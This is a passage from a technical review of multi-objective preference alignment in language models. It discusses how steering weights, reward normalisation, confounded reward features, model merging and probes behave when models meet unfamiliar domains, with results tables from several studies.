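Many side effects followed correlations in ordinary text. For example, difficult writing is usually formal, and Llama-3.3-70B tended to raise formality when a request called for harder text without mentioning formality. Its steering error was 0.40 for requests that followed the correlation, such as harder and more formal, and 0.54 for requests that went against it, such as harder and less formal. These correlations can differ between kinds of text, so side effects in one domain may not predict those in another, although Chang and colleagues did not test this.

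The researchers tried three remedies. More detailed prompts cut the miscalibration of Llama-3.1-8B from 0.67 to 0.44, but side effects remained severe even when the prompt told the model to change nothing else. Selecting the best of four drafts lowered the same small model's steering error to 0.40, below GPT-4.1's 0.43 for a single answer. The model could therefore produce good rewrites but rarely did, and each doubling of the number of drafts lowered the error by 0.03 at most. The researchers also selected drafts with the same formulas they used to score the result, so a system that selects with imperfect reward models would probably gain less.

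The third remedy was reinforcement learning, tried on Llama-3.1-8B with two qualities, difficulty and formality. Each request changed only one of them. The table gives average scores on 1,024 requests about unseen texts. Lower scores are better.

| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | Steering error | Miscalibration | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Best of 128 drafts, before training | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
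| Trained to reduce miscalibration only | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Trained to reduce side effects only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |
| Trained to reduce steering error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |

The untrained model probably had few side effects because it changed the text so little. It copied the original in 13 per cent of cases, and its average error in the requested direction was about as large as the requested change. Training on the full steering error ended the copying and cut miscalibration by 70 per cent, but did not reduce side effects. Side effects more than doubled when the training objective had no term for them.

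Chang and colleagues also tested requests to change both qualities at once. Before training, side effects were 0.330 on requests that went against the correlation and 0.216 on requests that followed it. After training, side effects were 0.317 and 0.322 respectively. They interpret the smaller difference, down from 0.114 to 0.005, as more independent control. But the difference shrank mostly because side effects rose on requests that followed the correlation, so, as with the generalisation gaps in summarisation, a smaller difference need not mean a better result.

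*Beyond Steering* tests whether a user can set qualities such as humour or persuasiveness at a chosen level. Simple prompts showed promise with one quality, but performance fell substantially with two. This drop matters for preference weights because they always involve at least two objectives. He and colleagues' method likewise lost its perfect ordering when they added a third objective.

### Five qualities on unfamiliar data

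Janiak and colleagues come closer to testing the balance, because they measured five qualities on both familiar and unfamiliar data. They tuned the original LLaMA-7B with PPO, DPO, KTO and ORPO on one mixture of general requests and safety preferences. They also used PPO's reward model to pick the best of 16 responses from the SFT model, which had no safety training. None of these systems has adjustable weights on the objectives, so each shows only one balance between them.

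For most qualities, Llama-3.1-70B compared each answer with a reference answer, and the score is the percentage of answers it rated at least as good. Safety covers harmful content, compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones. Proactivity measures whether a model that refuses a harmful request also offers guidance or a safe alternative. Diversity is an index of how much 16 answers to the same prompt differ, multiplied here by 100.

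For factuality, conciseness and diversity, the first new source in the table is AlpacaEval and the second is a set of harder instructions. For safety and proactivity, the first is BeaverTails and the second is DataAdvisor. Each cell lists the methods from best to worst.

| Quality | Familiar data | First new source | Second new source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | KTO 80, PPO 78, ORPO 78, DPO 77, best-of-16 76, SFT 74 | KTO 67, DPO 66, best-of-16 63, ORPO 62, SFT 61, PPO 59 | KTO 86, DPO 85, best-of-16 83, ORPO 81, SFT 76, PPO 75 |
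| Conciseness | PPO 62, ORPO 62, SFT 61, best-of-16 51, DPO 43, KTO 40 | PPO 56, SFT 49, ORPO 44, best-of-16 34, KTO 32, DPO 26 | SFT 58, PPO 55, ORPO 53, KTO 38, best-of-16 37, DPO 30 |
| Safety | DPO 99, KTO 98, PPO 96, best-of-16 94, ORPO 93, SFT 86 | DPO 92, PPO 86, KTO 80, ORPO 71, best-of-16 69, SFT 60 | PPO 98, DPO 98, KTO 77, ORPO 69, best-of-16 51, SFT 39 |
| Proactivity | DPO 94, KTO 86, best-of-16 75, ORPO 73, PPO 67, SFT 54 | DPO 63, PPO 46, KTO 37, ORPO 23, best-of-16 20, SFT 10 | DPO 75, PPO 33, KTO 24, ORPO 19, best-of-16 4, SFT under 1 |
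| Diversity | ORPO 49, PPO 48, DPO 47, SFT 47, KTO 46 | ORPO 56, PPO 54, SFT 54, DPO 52, KTO 50 | ORPO 51, PPO 50, SFT 50, KTO 50, DPO 49 |

The paper prints 96.6 for DPO's safety on familiar data, but the gaps it reports imply 98.6, which the table uses.

When the data change, KTO stays first for factuality, DPO for proactivity and, narrowly, ORPO for diversity. PPO falls from joint second to last for factuality but rises from fifth to second for proactivity. The largest change is in the spread of the safety scores. The four preference methods are within 6 points of each other on familiar data, but 21 points apart on BeaverTails and 29 on DataAdvisor. DPO wrongly refused fewer than 3 per cent of harmless requests on every dataset, so its safety score does not come from refusing everything.

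The rankings are more reliable than the size of each drop, because each dataset has its own reference answers. DataAdvisor's references are unusually detailed and supportive, which makes them hard to match on proactivity. The conciseness results are the least reliable, because the judge agreed with human annotators only 63 per cent of the time, compared with 98 per cent on safety. The paper's tables also give conflicting results for PPO's conciseness at a lower sampling temperature.

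Best-of-16 selection shows more clearly how the balance can shift, because it chooses among the SFT model's own drafts, so any change in the scores comes from the reward model's choices. On familiar data, selection lowered the conciseness score from 61 to 51. With the same reward model, it lowered the score from 53 to 12 on summaries of Reddit posts, a third new source, while producing the highest factuality score of any method, 88.

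The safety ranking of DPO and KTO reversed when Janiak and colleagues repeated the experiment, without PPO, on a different language model. With LLaMA, DPO complied with 11 per cent of harmful requests on BeaverTails and 2 per cent on DataAdvisor, while KTO complied with 29 and 34 per cent. With Qwen2, DPO complied with 42 per cent on both and KTO with 17 and 16 per cent. This undermines the paper's statement that the trade-offs are consistent across the two models. A developer can't assume that the method with the best balance on one model will also have the best balance on another.

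### What uneven losses would do to a Pareto front

Comparing KTO with DPO on LLaMA shows how much a trade-off can change. On familiar data, KTO scored 3.2 points higher than DPO on factuality and 0.6 points lower on safety. On AlpacaEval and BeaverTails, the factuality gain was 0.7 points and the safety loss was 11.4. On the harder instructions and DataAdvisor, the gain was 0.8 points and the loss was 20.7. Differences of less than a point are probably noise, but the increase in the safety loss is too large to be noise. A developer who chose KTO based on the familiar data would have given up much more safety on the new data, for less factuality, than the familiar results suggested.

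These are two training methods, not two weight settings of one model. No study discussed so far has measured how a complete Pareto front changes in a new domain, so the consequences for adjustable weights are an inference. Let $L_i(\mathbf{w})$ be the points that objective $i$ loses in the new domain at weights $\mathbf{w}$:

$$J_i^{\text{new}}(\mathbf{w}) = J_i(\mathbf{w}) - L_i(\mathbf{w})$$

If each objective loses a fixed amount at every setting, the front moves but keeps its shape, even if harmlessness loses 20 points and helpfulness only 5. Raising a weight then has the same effect as before. But a developer who chose a setting because it scored 80 for harmlessness would now get a score of 60.

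If the loss varies with the weights, the front changes shape. In this invented example, each cell gives helpfulness first and harmlessness second.

| Weight on harmlessness | Familiar domain | Loss | New domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 80 / 60 | 5 / 5 | 75 / 55 |
| 0.5 | 70 / 75 | 5 / 10 | 65 / 65 |
| 0.8 | 55 / 90 | 5 / 25 | 50 / 65 |

In the new domain, raising the weight from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers helpfulness by 15 points without improving harmlessness. The 0.8 setting was a reasonable choice before, but it is no longer on the Pareto front. Janiak and colleagues' results make such variation plausible, since safety on BeaverTails fell by 7 points with DPO and 22 with ORPO after training on the same data. The differences between weight settings of a single method could be smaller, or larger for settings that training rarely covered.

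Even if the front survives intact, the old weights may not suit the new prompts. *Preference Orchestrator* (2025) supposes that each prompt $x$ has its own ideal weights, $\mathbf{w}^*(x)$, and derives a minimum for the loss from using other weights $\mathbf{w}$:

$$\text{loss}(\mathbf{w}, x) \ge c\, \|\mathbf{w}^*(x) - \mathbf{w}\|^2$$

Doubling the distance from the ideal weights therefore quadruples the minimum loss. The constant $c$ is larger when the KL penalty is weaker. The proof assumes a model that is optimal for the weights it is given, so a user with fixed weights would incur at least this loss even if the model followed those weights perfectly.

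## Why can the same weight have a different effect in a new domain?

A developer who copies the weights 0.5 and 0.5 from a chat assistant to a contract summariser may get a different balance for any of four reasons. The scores may have a wider or narrower spread on the new prompts. Two qualities that always went together in training may not do so in the new domain. The method may handle weights it wasn't trained on with a rule that works only for familiar text. Contracts may also need a different compromise. Mathematics or tests on familiar data support parts of the first three explanations, while the last is mostly conjecture. No study discussed so far has traced a failure in a new domain to any of the four.

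### The spread of the scores

The influence of an objective depends on how much its scores vary as well as on its weight. Karmakar, Parvatikar and colleagues (2026), in *Swiss-Knife*, prove this for systems that choose among drafts. Take a set of candidate answers to one prompt, and let $m_i$ and $s_i$ be the mean and standard deviation of their scores on objective $i$. Each score is then

$$r_i(y) = m_i + s_i\, z_i(y),$$

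where $z_i(y)$ is the number of standard deviations by which answer $y$ beats the average. The weighted sum becomes

$$\sum_i w_i\, r_i(y) = \sum_i w_i\, m_i + \sum_i (w_i s_i)\, z_i(y).$$

The first sum on the right is the same for every candidate, so it can't affect the choice. In the second, objective $i$ counts with $w_i s_i$ rather than $w_i$. Its share of the influence, or effective weight, is

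$$\tilde{w}_i = \frac{w_i s_i}{\sum_j w_j s_j}.$$

| Weights, helpfulness / harmlessness | Spreads | Weight times spread | Share of influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 1 / 1 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 50% / 50% |
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.4 / 1.6 | 0.2 / 0.8 | 20% / 80% |
| 0.8 / 0.2 | 0.4 / 1.6 | 0.32 / 0.32 | 50% / 50% |

If the first row describes the familiar domain and the second the new one, equal weights give harmlessness most of the influence in the new domain. To restore the balance there, the developer would have to set the weight for harmlessness to 0.2 and the other weight to 0.8.

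The algebra holds for any set of scores, so it doesn't show that spreads really differ between domains, but there are reasons to expect that they do. The DPO loss penalises a wrong scale for the implicit reward on the training pairs, because Bradley–Terry ties the lead in score to the share of raters who prefer the answer, but nothing in the loss does so on other prompts. Karmakar and colleagues' claim that DPO training fixes neither the scale nor the offset is therefore slightly too strong about the scale. Retraining can also shrink the spread. Puri and Prakash's training on polite medical answers cut one reward model's average lead for sound advice by about 92 per cent. If the whole spread shrank in proportion, and the two objectives had equal spreads before, a weight of 0.5 on that model would carry about 7 per cent of the influence.

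The closest measurement is older and comes from a single dataset. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) took 10 test prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness data, sampled 100 answers to each, and compared each answer's score with its rank among the 100. If the reward model were well calibrated, the score would rise evenly with the rank. On most prompts it did not, and the size of the deviation varied. The same gain in score can therefore be a large improvement on one question and a trivial one on another. The study used only ten prompts, all from the dataset that trained the reward model, so variation across domains could be larger or smaller.

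Similar effects appear when developers train on several rewards instead of choosing among drafts. *MO-GRPO* (2025) reports that GRPO, which compares each answer with a group of others, gives the most weight to whichever reward has the highest variance. In a worked example in *CorrGRPO* (2026), one of three rewards accounts for 91 per cent of the total variance, although it correlates only weakly with the others. *Two is better than one* (2026) measured this effect in a model rewarded both for agreeing with its other answers and for being certain. Without normalisation, the certainty reward had roughly ten times as much influence on each training update as the agreement reward, and accuracy fell.

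### Putting the scores on one scale

The obvious fix is to normalise the scores, as Karmakar and colleagues' system does. At each step, it uses a small model to draft seven continuations of an answer, and three DPO-trained versions of a larger model score the drafts for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The system then subtracts each objective's mean score $m_i$ and divides by the spread $s_i$, as GRPO does with the rewards in a group. The normalised scores, $\hat{r}_i(y)$, have a spread of about 1 for all three objectives, so each objective counts in proportion to its weight. Stretching or shifting a reward model's scores no longer affects the result. Normalising changes which weights lead to each compromise, but not which compromises a weighted sum can reach.

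The researchers then removed the normalisation and repeated the test on 60 prompts, each with seven weight settings. A language model scored the answers on scales from 0 to 1.

| Quality judged | With normalisation | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Answer quality, including helpfulness | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Honesty | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Safety | 0.96 | 0.97 |

The raw spreads were 0.0050 for harmlessness, 0.0035 for helpfulness and 0.0008 for honesty. Karmakar and colleagues calculate that, at equal weights, harmlessness has 52 per cent of the influence, helpfulness 39 per cent and honesty 9 per cent. They regard the results as confirming this, because honesty declined most and safety did not decline.

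The settings that put all the weight on one objective cast doubt on this reading. When all the weight is on honesty, unequal spreads can't reduce its influence. Yet honesty at that setting was only 0.40 without normalisation, compared with 0.65 with it on a larger set of prompts, so something else must have caused much of the loss. The system also ranks the drafts in a tournament that takes fluency into account. Without normalisation, the tournament result and the objective scores entered the final choice on scales that differed by a factor of 524, so the tournament result outweighed all three objectives. Karmakar and colleagues acknowledge that their test removed normalisation everywhere and can't separate its roles. Safety also had little room to change, since the model scored 0.98 without any steering.

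Normalisation did not produce good control either. The rank correlation between the weight on an objective and the judged result was 0.21 with normalisation and −0.01 without, and with so few settings neither differs reliably from zero. With normalisation, honesty scored 0.65 when it had all the weight and 0.69 when it had none and helpfulness and harmlessness shared the weight. The experiment confirms that raw spreads can be very unequal, but it does not confirm that equalising them gives the weights reliable control over the results.

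### Why normalising can't repair wrong scores

Normalising a reward model's scores preserves the order in which it ranks answers. A model that ranks harmful advice above sound advice will still do so afterwards, and if its scores varied little before, normalising gives the mistake more influence.

Noise causes a subtler problem. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) treats a score as the sum of true quality $f$ and random error with variance $\tau^2$. The error's share of the variance is

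$$\frac{\tau^2}{\mathrm{Var}(f) + \tau^2}.$$

Suppose the error in the scores has a standard deviation of 0.3. If true quality has a standard deviation of 1 on familiar prompts, error makes up 8 per cent of the variance in scores. If true quality has a standard deviation of only 0.3 on unfamiliar prompts, error makes up half. Normalising gives both sets of scores the same spread, so the unreliable scores influence training as much as the reliable ones. In the paper's experiments with a reward model's scores, leaving out the division by the standard deviation improved the quality and variety of the answers. When the reward had no noise, leaving it out made little difference.

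Even with perfectly accurate scores, a small spread may show that an objective matters little for that prompt. If a user asks for a cake recipe and all seven drafts are harmless, the harmlessness score should barely affect the choice. Normalising within the prompt magnifies tiny differences in harmlessness until they count as much as real differences in helpfulness. A developer therefore has to choose between leaving scores unnormalised, so that a weight's influence changes with the prompts, and normalising them, so that a weight keeps its influence even when the drafts barely differ on that objective.

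Balashankar and colleagues' repair uses ranks instead of standard deviations. They replace each score with the share of the reference model's answers that it beats:

$$C(x,y) = P_{z \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big(r(x,y) > r(x,z)\big)$$

Ties count as half when computing an answer's rank. Apart from ties, ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1 on every prompt, so the method corrects any distortion of the scores that preserves their order, not just stretching and shifting. The team estimated the ranks from 100 sampled answers per prompt. By the paper's error bound, such estimates are within 0.14 of the exact values 95 per cent of the time. In single-objective training, ranks gave better results than raw scores on both helpfulness and harmlessness. But ranks also preserve a wrong order, and they spread seven equally harmless recipes across the whole scale.

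Equal spreads still don't guarantee equal influence if the objectives are correlated. Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, show how far the weighted total moves together with each normalised score. For two objectives with correlation $\rho$, the covariances are

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\text{total}, \hat{r}_1) = w_1 + \rho\, w_2, \qquad \mathrm{Cov}(\text{total}, \hat{r}_2) = w_2 + \rho\, w_1.$$

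With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the results are:

| Correlation | Covariance with objective 1 | Covariance with objective 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.8 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| −0.5 | 0.55 | −0.05 |

At a correlation of 0.8 the two objectives are almost equally important to the total. At −0.5, answers with a higher total tend to be slightly worse on the second objective, even though its weight is positive. So a change in correlation between domains would change the weights' effect, even after normalisation. The correlation between helpfulness and harmlessness differed between Fu and colleagues' two datasets, though only slightly and with different reward models.

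Whether this is a fault depends on what the user wants from the weights. Olaleye and colleagues point out that someone who wants to maximise the weighted sum of the original scores doesn't need to correct for correlation, but someone who wants a weight of 0.3 to apply only to what is distinctive about an objective does. The team tried such a correction while training a small Qwen2.5 model to call software tools. With three or four rewards, it raised the total reward in training but did not improve accuracy on held-out tasks. The correction can also backfire by turning a positive weight negative. With weights of 1 and 0.3, this happens to the second reward when the correlation exceeds 0.55. In a mathematics experiment where the rewards for accuracy and correct format were nearly identical, the format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13.

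### Qualities that never came apart in training

A reward model can also give the right scores for the wrong reason. Suppose that in a harmlessness dataset every winning answer withholds dangerous details and includes a warning, and every losing answer does neither. A simple reward model gives an answer $a$ points for withholding the details and $b$ points for the warning. The winner always leads by $a + b$ points, so the data can determine $a + b$ but not how it is divided between $a$ and $b$.

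On new prompts, an answer may have one feature without the other. Answer X withholds the details without giving a warning, and answer Y gives a warning and then the details.

| Credit for withholding / warning | Loss on every training pair | Score of X | Score of Y | Preferred answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 / 0.2 | 0.13 | 1.8 | 0.2 | X |
| 1.0 / 1.0 | 0.13 | 1.0 | 1.0 | Neither |
| 0.2 / 1.8 | 0.13 | 0.2 | 1.8 | Y |

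All three models fit the training data equally well and would get the same result on held-out pairs from the same source. But in a new domain, raising the weight on harmlessness in the last model favours answers that contain dangerous details and a warning, because the weight the user set for harmlessness, say 0.7, now applies to warnings.

Training does settle on one split, but that split doesn't necessarily reflect what the raters cared about. If this simple model starts with no credit for either feature and learns by gradient descent, it gives equal credit to features with equal numerical values. If the network represents the warning with a number twice as large as the other feature's, the warning contributes four times as much to the score, because both its coefficient and its value are twice as large. Online training doesn't remove the ambiguity by itself, since its reward model learned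 from the same pairs.

The weight between two objectives can have no observable effect during development but change which answer scores higher in a new domain. If each answer's helpfulness score $r_1$ equals its correctness score $r_2$ on the development prompts, $w r_1 + (1-w) r_2$ is the same for every $w$. Suppose that on new prompts one answer scores 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.4 for correctness, and another scores the reverse. The first answer then has the higher combined score only if $w$ is above 0.5.

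In *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, Tsoi and Dönmez (2026) found such near-agreement in HelpSteer, a dataset of answers that human annotators scored for several qualities. Helpfulness and correctness favoured different answers in only 2.7 per cent of the pairs that had a preference on both, so a model could learn the difference between them from only about one in 37 of those pairs. For helpfulness and coherence, the figure was 6.7 per cent.

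Correlation between objectives before training also predicted the results poorly on a second dataset, UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 scored. In the starting model's answers, helpfulness correlated at 0.81 to 0.88 with honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following. Similarly high correlations on HelpSteer had preceded improvements on both objectives at every weight, but on UltraFeedback the second objective got worse at every weight. Tsoi and Dönmez found that the trained models wrote very long, repetitive answers, and that blocking repetition raised both scores by 0.10 to 0.15. So repetition, which was not one of the objectives, affected the measured trade-off. The experiments on the two datasets also used different language models, and each training run used one random seed, so the difference in results may have other causes.

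In the simple reward model, the ambiguity is a mathematical fact, and Tsoi and Dönmez measured how rarely some objectives disagree. The idea that confounding explains why weights lose their effect in new domains is still a conjecture, though it would fit the reward models' bias towards detailed answers on RM-Bench.

### Settings that nobody trained

Parameter averaging and multi-objective decoding train one model per objective, then combine the models to cover intermediate settings without optimising those settings directly. According to Lee and colleagues, these methods assume linearity, either in the parameters or in the logits, the raw numbers from which a model calculates token probabilities.

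Parameter averaging assumes that an averaged model scores at least as well on every objective as the average of the original models' scores. Rame and colleagues add that this assumption relies on the models sharing a good pre-trained starting point. *Self-Soupervision* (2026), a study of vision models, notes that researchers know of only a few cases in which this kind of assumption holds. Since a model's score on each objective is an average over prompts, the assumption can hold on one dataset and fail on another.

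Karmakar and colleagues used parameter averaging as a comparison method, and their scores allow a check of the hypothesis.

| Weight on helpfulness / harmlessness | Quality | Safety | Honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 0 | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.54 |
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| 0 / 1 | 0.41 | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| Average of the first and third rows | 0.56 | 0.95 | 0.51 |

The averaged model scores higher than the average of the two original models on all three measures, as the hypothesis requires. The same is true of the other three mixtures tested. But the effect of changing the weights is very uneven. Quality falls by 0.04 when the weight on harmlessness rises from zero to half, and by another 0.27 when it rises from half to full. The hypothesis allows this because it sets only a minimum for the scores in between.

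It doesn't promise the best compromise either. Imagine a model with a single parameter $\theta$, where objective $i$ is best at $\theta_i$ and gets worse with the square of the distance, $J_i(\theta) = -a_i(\theta - \theta_i)^2$. The best setting for two weighted objectives is

$$\theta^* = \frac{w_1 a_1 \theta_1 + w_2 a_2 \theta_2}{w_1 a_1 + w_2 a_2}.$$

The steepness $a_i$ plays the same role here as the spread of the scores did earlier. Let $\theta_1$ be 0 and $\theta_2$ be 1, with equal weights. Averaging always gives 0.5, which is correct if the two objectives are equally steep. If the second is four times as steep, the best setting is 0.8. Steepness depends on the prompts, so averaging could be right in one domain and wrong in the next. *Bone Soups* (2025) gives a similar example with two parameters, in which averaging gives (2, 0) and the best compromise is (2, −0.6). Training each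 original model on a mixture of rewards brings the result to (2, −0.58).

Tsoi and Dönmez tested the idea on real models. They trained models for helpfulness and harmlessness at weights 0.2 apart, merged neighbouring models to reach the weights halfway between, and compared the merged models with models trained directly at those weights. Merging helped cover more trade-offs, but it did not consistently match direct training, even though the gaps were small and the comparison used the training dataset.

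Multi-objective decoding has an exact formula for whole answers, but it has to generate them one token at a time. Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026) explain in *PoEM* that the two versions generally differ because the token-level method rescales the probabilities after every token, by an amount that depends on the text so far. Suppose two models each open an answer with A or B with equal probability. After B, both always continue in the same way. After A, the first model produces one continuation 98 per cent of the time, and the second produces a different one 98 per cent of the time. With equal weights, token-level mixing opens with A half the time, because both models give A that probability. The whole-answer formula opens with A only 22 per cent of the time, because it lowers the probability of answers whose later tokens the models disagree on. The error depends on how often an opening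 leads to such a conflict, which can change with the prompts.

Hamidieh and colleagues propose a check that needs no further training. They take sample answers, score them with the reward that the mixture is supposed to serve, and measure how well a weighted sum of the models' implicit rewards predicts those scores:

$$\text{coverage} = 1 - \frac{\text{squared prediction error}}{\text{total squared variation of the scores}}$$

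A value of 1 means perfect prediction, while a low value suggests the mixture may be unreliable. They recommend using samples similar to those the mixture will be used on, so a developer could calculate coverage separately for each domain. In their own language-model experiments, however, the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts. When the target was a combination of known rewards, mixing achieved most of the improvement that reinforcement learning would have. They also found that the models' changes can partly cancel when mixed, leaving the mixture closer to the reference model than a directly trained model would be, so they increased the mixture's strength in some experiments.

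The *Swiss-Knife* comparison is weak evidence against decoding, although the results look much worse for it, with an average quality of 0.35 and refusals on two thirds of the prompts. With all the weight on helpfulness, decoding and parameter averaging should both reduce to the same helpfulness model, yet decoding scored 0.36 for quality and parameter averaging scored 0.71. This suggests a problem with the implementation rather than with mixing.

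### Prompts that need a different balance

A weight can also have the same effect in a new domain and still be wrong for it. Tsoi and Dönmez remark in passing that users should be able to choose the compromise that suits their context. A chemistry teacher and a poison helpline may want different balances between completeness and caution in answering the same question.

The bound from *Preference Orchestrator* allows a rough calculation. Suppose that half the prompts in the familiar domain ideally need a harmlessness weight of 0.2 and the other half need 0.8. The fixed weight with the lowest minimum loss is then 0.5, with an average bound of $0.18c$, where $c$ is the constant in the bound. If 90 per cent of the prompts in a new domain need 0.8 and the rest need 0.2, the best fixed weight rises to 0.74, with an average bound of $0.065c$. A developer who keeps 0.5 still faces a bound of $0.18c$,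 nearly three times as high. Even 0.74 is not ideal for any prompt, since each needs either 0.2 or 0.8. Accurately predicting the weight for each prompt would avoid this mismatch.

The calculation relies on the assumption that each prompt has one ideal set of weights, and none of these studies measured ideal weights in two domains. Karouzos and colleagues' culinary judge gives a hint that they may differ, since it scored the same answers lower than the general judge did. But it used a different idea of helpfulness, not a different balance between objectives. Tests that score both domains with the same reward models can't detect a difference in ideal weights. A developer would need to ask people who know the new domain which compromise they prefer.

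## Do attribute scores, weights and internal directions still explain the model?

A weight that suits a new domain can still mislead people about what the model is doing there. Multi-objective systems are appealing partly because of their interpretability, meaning that people can understand why a model behaves as it does. Separate scores for honesty and verbosity, or a weight of 0.7 on harmlessness, seem to explain the model's behaviour in a way that a single reward of 0.8 does not. Researchers also look for explanations in a model's activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer computes as it processes text. They treat each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, in which a direction may correspond to a quality such as harmfulness.

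| What a developer reads | Claimed explanation | What must hold in a new domain |
|---|---|---|
| Named attribute scores | Why the reward model preferred an answer | Each score still measures the quality in its name |
| Weights | What the model is pursuing | Each weight still has its intended influence on the answers |
| Directions in the activations | Where the network represents a preference | The direction still tracks the preference, and moving along it still changes behaviour |

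A model can give good answers in a new domain even if all three explanations are false, so accuracy alone doesn't test them.

### What a named score explains

ArmoRM, a reward model from 2024, is still a useful example because it shows both scores and weights. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, started from an ordinary reward model with 8 billion parameters and froze it. They then fitted a layer that reads 19 attribute scores, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity, from its final activations. A second small network, the gate, reads the prompt and gives each attribute a weight. Safety can therefore count heavily for a dangerous request and hardly at all for a mathematics problem. The total score is

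$$R(x,y) = \sum_i g_i(x)\, r'_i(x,y),$$

where $g_i(x)$ is the gate's weight for attribute $i$ and $r'_i$ is the attribute's score after a correction for length. The gate sees only the prompt, so it gives every answer the same weights, and the lead of one answer over another splits exactly into contributions:

$$R(x,y_1) - R(x,y_2) = \sum_i g_i(x)\,\big[r'_i(x,y_1) - r'_i(x,y_2)\big]$$

In this invented example, safety has 70 per cent of the weight but does not affect the choice, because both answers are equally safe.

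| Attribute | Gate's weight | Lead of answer 1 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| Helpfulness | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| Honesty | 0.1 | −0.2 | −0.02 |
| Total | 1.0 | – | 0.08 |

The arithmetic that combines attribute scores and weights is exact in every domain, so we can see which scores produced a preference. But we can't tell from it whether the "safety" score still measures safety in a new domain or something else, such as the presence of a warning.

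The correction for length depends on the data even more directly. Most of ArmoRM's raw scores rise with verbosity, so Wang and colleagues subtract a multiple of the verbosity score from each:

$$r'_i = r_i - \lambda_i\, r_{\text{verbose}}$$

Wang and colleagues choose $\lambda_i$ so that the corrected score has no correlation with verbosity on one reference dataset, UltraFeedback. Suppose the helpfulness score rises by 0.5 for every point of verbosity on that dataset. With ordinary linear correlation, $\lambda_i$ would be 0.5 (Wang and colleagues used rank correlation, but the idea is the same). If helpfulness rises by only 0.2 per point in a new domain, the corrected helpfulness score falls by 0.3 per point and so penalises long answers. If helpfulness rises by 0.8 per point, the corrected score still rises by 0.3 per point and so favours long answers.

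ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the model it started from and 89.3 for a reward model with 340 billion parameters. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) reports similar success on RewardBench 2 for SARM, which calculates its score from sparse features (a large set of internal features, only a few of which are active at once). SARM's results suggest that an interpretable design doesn't have to make a reward model less accurate. But both benchmarks measure how well a model ranks answers, so they can't show whether a score or feature keeps its meaning on a different kind of text.

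Explanations drawn from deeper in the network can fail even on standard data. In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) examined ArmoRM and Skywork, another open reward model, each on about 695 pairs of answers from RewardBench. A reward model's internal blocks add their outputs to a running total, so Nadaf could divide the final score into a contribution from each block. Nadaf then swapped a block's activations between the better and the worse answer and measured how much the score changed. If these contributions explained the score, the blocks with the largest contributions should have had the largest effects, but the average rank correlation between contribution and effect was −0.26 for Skywork and −0.03 for ArmoRM.

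Nadaf suggests that other blocks compensate when one changes. The tool's default for ArmoRM also averages the 19 attributes and leaves out the gate, so the ArmoRM figure may not describe the model's real score. ArmoRM's attribute contributions can't compensate for each other in this way, because the model adds them up in its last step, so removing one changes the total by exactly that contribution. It is still uncertain how the network arrived at each attribute score.

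### What a weight explains

Wang and colleagues trained ArmoRM's gate on overall rankings, which don't show which attribute decided a comparison. When the scores for two attributes nearly always agree, as Tsoi and Dönmez found for helpfulness and correctness in HelpSteer, the rankings barely determine how the gate divides the weight between them. A weight of 0.6 on correctness would then be poor evidence that the reward model scores true answers above merely helpful ones.

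An objective's influence depends on how much its scores vary as well as on its weight, so the same weights can result in different priorities in different domains. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, cites experiments in which reward-model scores varied much more on out-of-distribution data. This changes the balance between objectives only if the scores for some spread out more than the scores for others.

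A weight that a user enters is even weaker evidence, because it records what the user wants from the language model, not what the model does. A harmlessness weight set to 0.7 still reads 0.7 even if it has no effect on the model's contract summaries. The weight explains the summaries only if changing it would change them.

### Probes that work only on familiar topics

Researchers often train a probe, a simple model that predicts a property from a network's activations, to find where the network represents a preference. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a coefficient and adds up the results, and the coefficients define a direction. ArmoRM's attribute layer is a set of linear probes on a frozen network, so evidence about probes is also relevant to its scores.

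In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) tested how well such a direction carries over. They had two open models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, choose between pairs of tasks from a pool of 6,000. From these choices they calculated a utility for each task, which is higher the more readily the model picks it, and trained a linear probe to predict the utilities. The study covers the models' own choices of task, not users' rankings of answers, and it uses no preference weights. It is relevant to multi-objective alignment because it shows how researchers should test a probe.

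On Gemma, the correlation between predicted and measured utilities was 0.87 for new tasks on familiar topics and 0.83 for topics that the team had left out of the training. On Qwen the figures were 0.94 and 0.87. So a probe can carry over to new topics. Gilg and colleagues then removed the probe's direction $\hat{w}$, scaled to length 1, from Gemma's activations $h$:

$$h' = h - (\hat{w} \cdot h)\,\hat{w}$$

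A new probe trained on what remained predicted utilities almost as well as the first probe on familiar topics, but its accuracy fell sharply on topics left out of its training.

Gilg and colleagues conclude that the remaining directions encode cues tied to particular topics. For example, if a model usually prefers fiction to mathematics, a probe that recognises these two topics can predict many of its choices without detecting a preference. The same probe could not predict choices about recipes. Tests on new tasks from the same topics would give researchers little reason to distrust the probe, so they have to leave whole topics out of its training data to expose the problem.

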